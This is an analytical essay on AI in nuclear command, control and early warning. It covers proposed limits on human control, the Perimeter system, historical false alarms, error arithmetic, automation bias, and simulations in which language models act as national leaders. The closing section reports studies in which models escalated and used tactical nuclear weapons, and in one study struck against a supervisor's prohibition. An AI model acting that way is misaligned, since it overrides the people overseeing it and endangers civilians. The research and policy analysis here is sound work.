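States have argued about this for more than a decade in UN talks on conventional autonomous weapons. Su and colleagues describe several rival standards. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for significant human control over the selection and attack of targets. A 2024 UN summary of states' views adds that operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings. They should also be able to use their judgement, limit the system's targets and area of operation, change its mission and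 switch it off.

France stresses a clear chain of human responsibility, and Pakistan wants national bodies that can investigate and provide redress. Britain says human involvement should vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The United States largely avoids the word "control" and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", so that machines carry out what commanders intend.

These standards don't all apply equally well to nuclear weapons. An inquiry after a mistaken nuclear launch comes too late to help, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Following a commander's intentions doesn't prevent a mistaken launch if the commander believes a false warning. The remaining standards are information, time and the power to refuse, which are also the easiest to write into a rule. A rule can list what an officer must see and how long she must have to decide. Experiments are needed to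 find out whether people use that time well.

Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control itself. Their officials have said in closed meetings that promising it could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Because of such doubts, the United States left the sentence on nuclear weapons out of the updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI.

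### Limits by kind of AI

A state could restrict certain types of AI instead of certain tasks. The American think tank CNAS (2025) distinguishes classification models, analytic and predictive models, generative AI and autonomy. Large language models are the type most often proposed for exclusion. Kimball considers them too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. The Federation of American Scientists, in its earlier memo on risk assessment, warned that people may trust their output too readily.

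Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a specialised model, so developers may still turn to language models, which have learned from text on many other subjects.

If language models were excluded, an inspector inside the same government could check compliance from a list of installed software. But the rule would permit a classifier that mistakes a cloud for a missile while forbidding a language model that corrects spelling in a maintenance log. It would also become outdated. Many current models already handle images as well as text, and a developer could argue that a model trained on radar tracks isn't a language model at all.

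### Criteria, frameworks and a moratorium

Lin offers six signs that a use of AI is less risky:

- Mistakes would have minor consequences.
- Businesses are pursuing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can check the output against a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- An independent safeguard can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Predictive maintenance probably meets all six criteria. Recommending a nuclear strike option fails the criteria on consequences and the right answer, and in a crisis it also fails the one on time. Lin says the criteria measure different things and have no common scale, so he sets no pass mark and holds only that meeting more of them is better. His list is useful to a government that wants to be careful, but a government that wants to install a system anyway could point to the four criteria it meets and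 ignore the other two.

Su and colleagues propose higher standards for higher-risk uses, as in the European Union's AI Act, and a shutdown mechanism of the kind that AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. But in a warning centre, switching off the AI during an attack would blind the officers unless the older displays still worked. Su and colleagues also consider limits on behaviour, modelled on the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea. These might restrict how countries use AI to track missile submarines, for example, but would not cover each country's internal warning software.

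The Federation of American Scientists combines a ban on AI launch authority with tests designed for each nuclear use. It wants testers to evaluate the software and its operators together in realistic conditions, but doesn't say what score a system must reach to pass. It also addresses function creep, which the other proposals mostly miss. An agency could adopt a tool for routine support and gradually start using it in decision-making, so the federation wants a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before any such change. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because a government can adopt it alone and an auditor can check whether the paperwork exists. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* would add regular reporting and independent audits.

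A moratorium would stop new uses of AI in chosen tasks until states agreed on tests. Shanahan's suggestion that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations supports this approach. He notes that no model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. That limitation also makes a moratorium hard to end, since no test could remove the doubt that justified it. Its drafters would have to set an end date or a required level of evidence in advance. They would also have to decide whether an update to existing software counts as a new use.

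### Perimeter and the case for automated retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Long describes it as "pre-delegation" by algorithm. Leaders set the conditions beforehand. If they had activated the system and those conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further action from them. By the usual accounts, the conditions included nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and loss of contact with the high command. Special rockets would then take off and broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces.

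Accounts of Perimeter disagree about whether a human had to release the launch order. In many, a small crew in a protected bunker had to do it, while in others the machinery could do it alone. If the crew existed, Perimeter delegated authority to a few officers, and the machine only signalled when they had it. The system is reportedly still in service, but those reports don't establish how the present version works. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later.

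Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated system of its own, because faster and stealthier weapons are shrinking the time a president has to respond. An enemy that believes it can kill the president before he orders retaliation may be tempted to try, but it gains nothing if the system retaliates anyway. Such a system could also calm a crisis, because a leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

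That calming effect depends on what triggers the system. A system that requires both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the capital can't mistake sunlight on a cloud for an attack, though it might misread a nuclear accident during a communications failure. If the system has to respond within a very short warning time, it must act on the warning itself, before anything has exploded. A false alarm could then trigger it, with no officer to question the warning. Either kind of system deters only enemies who know that it exists and believe that it works.

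McGuire replies that the United States has little to gain from automating retaliation. In his view, Russia did so because its leaders didn't trust their own people to carry out an order, whereas American commanders train to obey a valid order and the government has planned extensively for the loss of the president. Long similarly argues that the Soviet Union lacked both a clear succession and trust between civilians and soldiers, so it couldn't comfortably use the American remedies.

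These replies are convincing for the United States as long as its presidential successors and communications would survive an attack, but they are weaker for a dictatorship. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that no government is likely to delegate launch to machines, now or later. Long is less sure, and imagines a leader who refuses to name an heir and prefers an AI copy of his own judgement. Perimeter supports Long at least partly, since it shows that one government has already built most of such a system. For such a state, a credible successor or a better-protected command post would address the same fear with less risk of an accidental war.

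### AI that strengthens human control

AI could also help people keep control. The Pentagon continuously vets everyone who works with its nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, substance misuse and security violations. Lin suggests that AI could flag items in this mass of information for a human reviewer. It could also help confirm a person's identity at the entrance to a weapons site, for instance by recognising their walk. Both uses meet several of Lin's criteria, although a false match at the gate would be serious if guards relied on the AI alone.

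Vaddi makes a similar case for AI in warning and decision support, because of the decision time it could save.

Peters wants to go further and use models to predict how an adversary would react. In his hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would weigh this alongside other advice. He writes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than people can.

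The condition is hard to establish because nobody can check whether 10% was right. The event has no close precedents and will happen at most once. The numbers may still help planners months before a crisis, when they have time to ask why the model predicts a strike on Guam and challenge the answer. In a ten-minute conference, the same 10% would look like a measurement. These models therefore make most sense in a limited role in peacetime planning.

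### One warning summary, several verdicts

Suppose that a language model summarises warning data for the duty officer, who has about a minute to report her judgement. Infrared satellites detect two heat sources over the ocean. A radar covering the area should be able to detect any missiles by now, but it has detected none. The model writes that there are two possible submarine launches, with "radar confirmation pending". The sentence is fluent and almost true, but the lack of radar detections is evidence against an attack, and the model presents it as evidence that hasn't arrived yet.

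| Proposed line | Verdict on the summary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on machine launch | Allowed | A person still decides on any strike |
| Kimball's firebreaks | Allowed | The model has no connection to launch authority |
| Ban on AI in assessment | Probably forbidden | The wording shapes the officer's judgement |
| Exclusion of language models | Forbidden | The accuracy of the summary makes no difference |
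| Lin's criteria | Doubtful | Businesses use similar tools, but the stakes are high and the time is short |
| Su and colleagues' risk tiers | Allowed after strict testing | The use would presumably count as high-risk |
| Federation of American Scientists' guardrails | Allowed only after its own review | Approval for routine reports wouldn't cover attack warnings |
| Moratorium | Forbidden for now | The use is new |

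The verdicts differ partly because the proposals differ on whether a summary counts as an assessment. They also differ on whether good test results can ever justify including a system. On Lin's list, much depends on whether the room's design lets the officer see the original sensor reports as well as the AI's summary. That determines whether the AI is separable from the rest of the system and whether she can compare its summary with the data.

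Excluding language models wouldn't fully solve the problem. A fixed template that prints "confirmation pending" whenever a radar reports no missiles would mislead the officer in the same way. A good rule should therefore protect the radar's negative report as well as restrict the model.

The sample clause below applies to a particular room and period, and it defines a breach by what appears on the screen, so nobody has to agree on what a language model is. It would still let a trained classifier flag a heat source, subject to whatever error rate the state sets. It doesn't cover intelligence summaries that officers read before the alarm.

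> From the moment a sensor reports a possible missile launch until the senior officer on duty signs the attack assessment, the warning centre shall not show the officers making that assessment any text that a machine-learning model has composed or shortened. During that time, it shall show each of them the separate, unedited report of every sensor covering the suspected launch area, including reports of no detection. It shall record what appears on their screens and keep the record for ten years. Showing such text once or omitting one report is a breach, even if the text was accurate and an officer approved it.

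## How few false alarms would be few enough?

A state that lets a trained classifier flag possible missile launches has to decide how often the classifier may be wrong. Even a very low error rate may not be safe enough. A warning system watches every day for a nuclear attack that has never come, so even a very rare fault will cause more alarms than attacks will. The danger of a false alarm also depends on what officers can check it against, as four alarms between 1979 and 1995 show.

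### Four alarms and what ended them

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles) showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Most accounts, including *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), attribute the false alarm to a training tape that someone loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) instead attributes it to test software that simulated an attack and somehow passed into the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that his investigators couldn't reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

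Officers ended the alarm by checking the separate sensors. Forden and colleagues recount that the raw satellite data showed no launches. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the radar sites weren't detecting an attack either, and that low political tension made people sceptical from the beginning.

A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending a message reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The Pentagon's display showed nothing for 12 minutes, then 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already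 landed.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) give three reasons why the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly.

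The alert still lasted 33 minutes. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, finds no good reason for its length, since NORAD had said several times that there was no attack. The duty officer at the Pentagon nevertheless called a higher-level conference, which led the Pacific forces' airborne command post to take off. The senators accepted that he called it to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which Podvig considers too generous. Podvig asks what would have happened if a sophisticated AI had produced the display. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its assessment.

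The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, explains that the software fix engineers had installed after the first alarm failed to prevent the second. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. Brown later told Carter that the suspect circuit had not failed again in tests.

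The false Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensor itself. A satellite network that had entered service that year reported an American missile launch, then four more. Forden and colleagues think that sunlight had reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Soviet designers had the satellites view the American missile fields at a grazing angle to keep out reflected sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor.

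Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked these warnings, decided that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that he also distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. All five reports came from one satellite and probably had one cause, even though they looked like growing evidence of an attack. If Petrov had passed the warning on as real, the result could have been a preliminary command that readied the system for a launch order, according to Chatham House, though that is still some way from a launch. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the next year, so that sunlight could not cause a false alarm in both at once.

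The alarm of 25 January 1995 is the closest of the four to an error by a trained classifier, because a computer mislabelled accurate radar data. Russian radars tracked a large research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. The rocket resembled a Trident, an American submarine missile. Its burnt-out third stage trailed behind it much as a Trident's first stage would, and it dropped its nosecone at a similar height. A computer compared the track with a database and identified a Trident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*. The rocket was flying away from Russia, but a warhead on that path could have exploded at high altitude and blinded the radars before a larger attack.

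Forden and colleagues believe the satellites resolved the alarm, because they were monitoring the American missile fields and detected no launches. Nobody outside Russia knows for certain how serious the alarm became. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) sets out the conflicting accounts. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews.

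### What counts as a false alarm?

Anyone setting a limit on false alarms would have to specify the stage at which officials start counting them. Hart and Goldwater give figures for the three levels of telephone conference that the American system used at the time.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
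| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, which includes the president | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the definition, the United States had thousands of false alarms in those 18 months, or 147, or four, or none. Most of the routine conferences were about something a sensor had really detected or a change in how the sensors were set up, so it would be unfair to call them all errors. Two of the four threat assessment conferences also concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile near the American coast. William Odom, a White House military aide woken by the conference call, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the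 first calculation of where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980).

The figures leave out the kind of error most relevant to AI. NORAD officials told the senators that a computer or communications link might send false information two or three times a year, but they had kept no records of these errors before June 1980. Without records, nobody can say whether a new AI system makes fewer mistakes than the equipment it replaces. It is probably best to count errors at the point where a warning first causes officers to act, for example by starting bomber engines, because that is easy to observe and comes well before a decision to launch.

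### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that an alarm sounds. The officers need to know how likely it is that an attack is under way, which is different from how often the sensor is right. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(alarm | attack) is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack.

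In a hypothetical case, the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, or about one attack every 2,700 years. A hypothetical sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. That would be a very good sensor. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater studied, American command-post displays showed a false mass attack on four days, or about one day in 137.

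Over 100 million days, attacks would occur on 100 days, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, even though it is right on 99.99% of peaceful days. Only 99 of the roughly 10,099 alarms would be real, so an officer who believed every alarm would be wrong about 99% of the time.

If a second sensor, just as good but based on different physics, must confirm each alarm, the two together detect 98 of the 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, the probability that both raise a false alarm on the same day is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 10,000, or one day in 100 million. That leaves 98 real alarms and one false one, so a joint alarm is real about 99% of the time, which is the mathematical case for dual phenomenology.

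The second sensor is just as useful when it detects nothing. If one sensor reports an attack and the other should also detect it but does not, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 1 in 10,000. Officers in 1979 and 1980 reasoned in roughly this way without a formula.

### When one model processes both feeds

The 99% figure depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a single AI model now processes both satellite and radar data, and 1% of false alarms appear in both feeds at once. A software update might cause these shared false alarms, or the model might have learned during training to classify some unusual but harmless pattern as an attack.

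In 100 million days, about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms now affect both feeds, and roughly one more joint false alarm arises by coincidence. The system still detects 98 real attacks, so a joint alarm is real in 98 cases out of 199, or about 49%, whereas before it was nearly certain to be real. This happens even though each sensor performs just as well as before and 99% of its false alarms still don't affect the other.

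An AI model could also improve each sensor without making the system safer. If it reduced each sensor's false alarms tenfold, but one in ten of the remaining errors affected both feeds, there would still be about 100 joint false alarms in 100 million days. An official who looked only at each sensor's error rate would miss this.

These results depend heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. The next table varies that chance while keeping the sensors the same.

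| Chance of an attack on a given day | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 99% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000, as in a severe crisis | 91% | 99.999% | 99.9% |

In a severe crisis, even a single sensor's alarm would look convincing. This would be justified if the chance of an attack had really risen to 1 in 1,000, but leaders may overestimate that chance, and an adversary's exercises and movements may also cause more false alarms than usual. A model that also weighed intelligence on the adversary, as Long suggests, would itself have to estimate the chance of an attack. It would be safer for the model to report only the strength of the sensor evidence.

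The United States is already developing software that could help reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi also suggests that AI could recognise a faulty sensor, which might have helped in some past alarms.

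Such tools can preserve the sensors' independence if they work alongside two separately processed feeds, giving officers a third assessment. If a fusion model replaces those feeds, officers have only one assessment. Dual phenomenology therefore requires separate software, training data and computers for each feed all the way to the officer's screen, as well as sensors that rely on different physics. Preferably, different teams would develop the two feeds, and at least one feed should probably run without machine learning. An attacker could also corrupt the data in both feeds at once, and would have good reason to try.

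### How many tests would prove it?

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%. For small *p*, this takes about 3/*p* trials.

| Claim | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial per day |
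|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |
| Both raise one together on fewer than 1 day in a million | 3 million | 8,200 years |
| Both raise one together on fewer than 1 day in 100 million | 300 million | 820,000 years |
| The system misses fewer than 1% of attacks | 300 attacks | Not possible |

If one test fails, the number of trials needed rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. Any significant change to the model means restarting the tests, because the old results came from a different program.

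Computers can shorten the wait by replaying recorded sensor data or simulating new days at high speed. But replaying the same quiet day 1,000 times does not give 1,000 independent trials, and a simulation includes only the conditions its programmers thought of. Soviet engineers had thought about sunlight reflecting off clouds and designed their satellites to avoid it, but the reflections still caused a false alarm.

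Testers have some real data on missile launches. American satellites reportedly detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, as Forden and colleagues note, and states regularly test long-range missiles. Testers can use these launches to check whether a classifier recognises a rocket plume, but not how it would perform in a mass nuclear attack, when the attacker might also be jamming radars or destroying satellites.

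Engineers could try to reduce the number of trials by testing each sensor separately and multiplying the error rates. Two sensors would then need 30,000 error-free trials each instead of 300 million together. But multiplying is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, which testers would also have to prove. To show that fewer than 1% of false alarms are shared, they would need about 300 false alarms, none of them shared. At one false alarm every 27 years, a single sensor would take about 8,200 years to produce that many. Testers could produce false alarms faster by deliberately feeding the system misleading inputs, but they would have to guess which inputs matter.

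Testing the software alone also leaves out the people who use it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the software tested together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Those tests would be slower, so they could never be run millions of times.

### Safety limits for warheads and reactors

Other areas of nuclear safety already have numerical limits. Since 1968 the US military has required that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, such as storage and transport. In an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million for each warhead involved. These limits are called the Walske criteria, after the Pentagon official who set them.

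Warhead designers place several barriers between a stray electrical signal and the detonators, and each barrier works differently. If three barriers each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, all three would fail together once in a billion cases. Testers can try each barrier thousands of times instead of testing a billion warheads. This approach suits AI in early warning less well. Engineers understand why a switch melts in a fire, but a model may fail on an input that nobody has thought to test.

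In civil nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a benchmark in 1986 that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Regulators estimate the risk with event trees and fault trees, diagrams that trace how one failure leads to another and assign a probability to each branch. They began this work with a major study in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, and expanded it afterwards.

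These limits use different units. The warhead limits apply to a single weapon, over its lifetime or in one accident, and the reactor benchmark applies to each reactor every year. A limit on accidental launch would apply to a country's entire command system, where a single failure could start a nuclear war. The existing limits don't cover that kind of failure. A warhead can meet its limit and still explode as designed after a president orders a strike because of a false alarm.

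### Saltini and Pan's one in ten million

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want to extend the reactor method to nuclear command. They propose that states agree on a general goal, that AI in NC3 should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use, and then set measurable limits, such as a risk of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. The limit would apply to the whole system, whatever its mix of AI and older technology, and each state could decide how to meet it. They want the United States and China to begin with a joint agreement and to research how to measure the risk.

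Their figure is an illustration, and they don't derive it from an estimate of the harm a nuclear war would do. It is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, although a nuclear war would be far more than ten times worse than a reactor accident. If all nine nuclear-armed states exactly met the limit, the combined risk would be about one in a million per year.

Saltini and Pan also sketch an event tree that begins with an AI system generating false threat data. Other systems may correct the error automatically, or operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, the false data lead to a recommendation to strike. Analysts would multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results across all kinds of initial error.

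Suppose the AI falsely reports an attack once a year. Backup systems and officers each miss the error 1 time in 100, and the leader then orders a launch 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the annual risk is one in a million, ten times Saltini and Pan's limit. Now suppose the officers rely on the same corrupted display as the backup systems, so they always miss the errors the backups miss. The risk rises to 1 in 10,000 a year, 1,000 times the limit. The assumption that the safeguards are independent affects the answer more than any of the three individual estimates.

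Critics of such a limit can reasonably object that nobody can estimate these probabilities. Shanahan has made the broader point that no model captures the whole command system in a crisis. The American investigators of 1979 and 1980 had the equipment and knew it had failed, yet they struggled to reproduce the faults. An analyst drawing an event tree a year earlier would probably have left both faults out. Human error is even harder to estimate, because an officer who checks an alarm carefully in an exercise may accept it too readily in a real crisis.

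Experience can't show that Saltini and Pan's limit has been met either. The United States has had ballistic missile warning radars since about 1960 and has never launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. If the risk had been constant throughout, the 3/*p* rule would support only the claim that it was below about 1 in 22 per year. Their limit is more than 400,000 times lower. The general goal is also impossible to verify this way, since a state that doesn't know its current risk can't show that AI has left it unchanged.

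Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They agree that probabilistic methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, and they want to keep several layers of protection alongside the numerical limit. They also concede that states may be unable to quantify the risks with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough on their own.

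Event trees are more convincing as a way to compare designs than as proof that a system is safe. They can show that processing both feeds with one model removes a safeguard, even if nobody knows the exact risk before or after. A government could reject a design on those grounds, but it shouldn't approve one based on a calculated risk of 1 in 11 million.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed attacks

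A strict limit on false alarms can cause a warning system to miss more real attacks. Hart and Goldwater describe the balance between missing a launch and flooding the system with irrelevant signals as "a continuing problem". In the hypothetical case, requiring two sensors to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%. Accepting an alarm from either sensor would reduce that share to 0.01%, but false alarms would be almost twice as frequent as with one sensor.

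Reducing false alarms can also delay a warning. Forden and colleagues believe that the Soviet satellites looked for infrared light at wavelengths that the atmosphere absorbs, which reduced the glare from sunlight but also hid the missile at first. At one likely wavelength, the satellites would not detect a missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, and at another, not until 30 to 40 kilometres. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning in exchange for fewer false alarms.

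False alarms can lead to missed attacks. Brown promised Carter to make sure that repeated false alarms didn't cause officers to ignore a real warning. Reducing false alarms may therefore make a true warning more credible, as long as the system doesn't reduce them by ignoring weak signals.

The right balance between false alarms and missed attacks depends on what a state plans to do with a warning. A missed attack does the most harm to a state that depends on launch on warning, while a state that can ride out an attack has more to fear from a false alarm. In 1979 Odom opposed launching land-based missiles on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive (2019). Podvig told Russia Matters that the standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory, which guards against false alarms but may mean losing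 some missiles.

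## Does a person in the loop control the decision?

Official promises of human control assume that a person who can reject a machine's wrong assessment usually will. Any estimate of the risk of accidental launch, such as Saltini and Pan's event tree, must include a figure for how often people reject wrong assessments.

We could measure whether an officer controls the decision by how often she approves correct assessments and how often she approves wrong ones. Suppose an officer rejects 10% of the machine's assessments, more or less at random. She approves 90% of the correct assessments and 90% of the wrong ones. A colleague approves 99% of the correct assessments but only 5% of the wrong ones. Both officers are in the loop and sometimes refuse, but only the colleague's refusals depend on whether the machine is right. If the machine produced one false attack assessment a year, the first officer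 would approve one about every 13 months, and her colleague would approve one about every 20 years.

An officer may approve a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, because she trusts the machine too much, because she has too little time, or because software has already removed the alternatives.

### Approving without controlling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. An officer may act on a false alert or overlook a real launch because the machine didn't flag it. The missed launch is harder to guard against, since nothing on the screen prompts her to check.

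Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then saw a suggestion attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, the participants' self-confidence and how competent the adviser was said to be also made a difference.

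The middle of that curve is the worrying part for a warning centre, because a short course on a new system might turn a sceptical officer into an overconfident one. The experiment can't show whether it would, because Horowitz and Kahn measured the experience people already had and didn't assign training at random. Those who knew a lot about AI may have differed in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public who had no colleagues to consult and weren't trying to prevent a war. Trained crews might do better, or they might do worse after years of seeing the same system be right.

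*The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026), an opinion piece for an American arms control group, treats the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as an example of automation bias. The incident is closer to a counterexample, since Petrov distrusted the satellites. But Getto also fairly asks what Petrov would have done with dozens of high-confidence alerts at once, each requiring a response.

Evidence from real operations is thin and mostly second-hand. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* relays a Bloomberg report on the American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The strike killed 157 people, according to UN investigators. Pentagon investigators reportedly found that officers had relied too heavily on the Maven targeting system, but they also blamed outdated intelligence and flawed imagery, so it is unclear how much this reliance contributed.

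Even a very sceptical officer needs time to act on her doubts. Getto describes an operator who must approve a thousand targets in a day, which leaves 29 seconds for each over an eight-hour shift. A missile warning officer faces far fewer alerts, but each may draw on many more sources. If she spent two seconds on each of the more than 300 sensors that feed NORAD's Pathfinder tool, she would need over ten minutes, which is more time than the president would have for the decision. In practice she would check only the few sensors that cover the suspected launch area, but she may rely on the software to identify them.

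Of these problems, the hardest for a decision-maker to notice is a model leaving out options. Suppose planners have twelve possible responses to an attack warning, and a model shows the president the three it ranks highest. He can choose freely among them and use all the time he has, but if the model ranked "wait for the radar" fourth, he never sees it. Human staff also leave options out, but a president can ask an adviser what else they considered, and the adviser may have argued for the missing option an hour earlier.

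### What language models choose in simulated crises

When software narrows the options a person sees, the effect on the decision depends on which options it tends to leave out. Researchers have studied this in language models by having the models play or advise national leaders.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as the leaders of invented countries, while another model worked out the consequences of each move. The leaders could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and the researchers scored their actions by severity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models showed statistically significant escalation early on, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were still more common and nuclear strikes were rare. A 2025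 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden, and better reasoning didn't eliminate it.

Those studies had no human players, so they couldn't show whether people would have escalated as much. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison by running a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then having language models simulate the same teams. According to a summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, the models and the experts broadly agreed in their general approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. The game had no nuclear options, so it offers little evidence about nuclear advice in particular.

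### Payne's 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two rival nuclear powers, in games focused on nuclear weapons. There were 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts.

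The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The often-quoted 95% figure from Payne's study is the share of games (20 out of 21) in which both sides at least *signalled* with nuclear weapons, for example by raising alert levels. Far fewer games, three at most, ended in strategic nuclear war. Only Gemini chose to go that far, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because simulated accidents had pushed an already extreme choice higher.

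The models commonly used tactical nuclear weapons, at rates Payne calls remarkably high by historical standards. Those rates may be slightly inflated, because the tactical column appears to count every model that scored 450 or more, and a threat of strategic strikes scores 850. A model that went straight to such a threat without firing anything would therefore seem to count as a user of tactical weapons.

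The percentages are also based on few cases. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so Gemini's 7% represents a single game.

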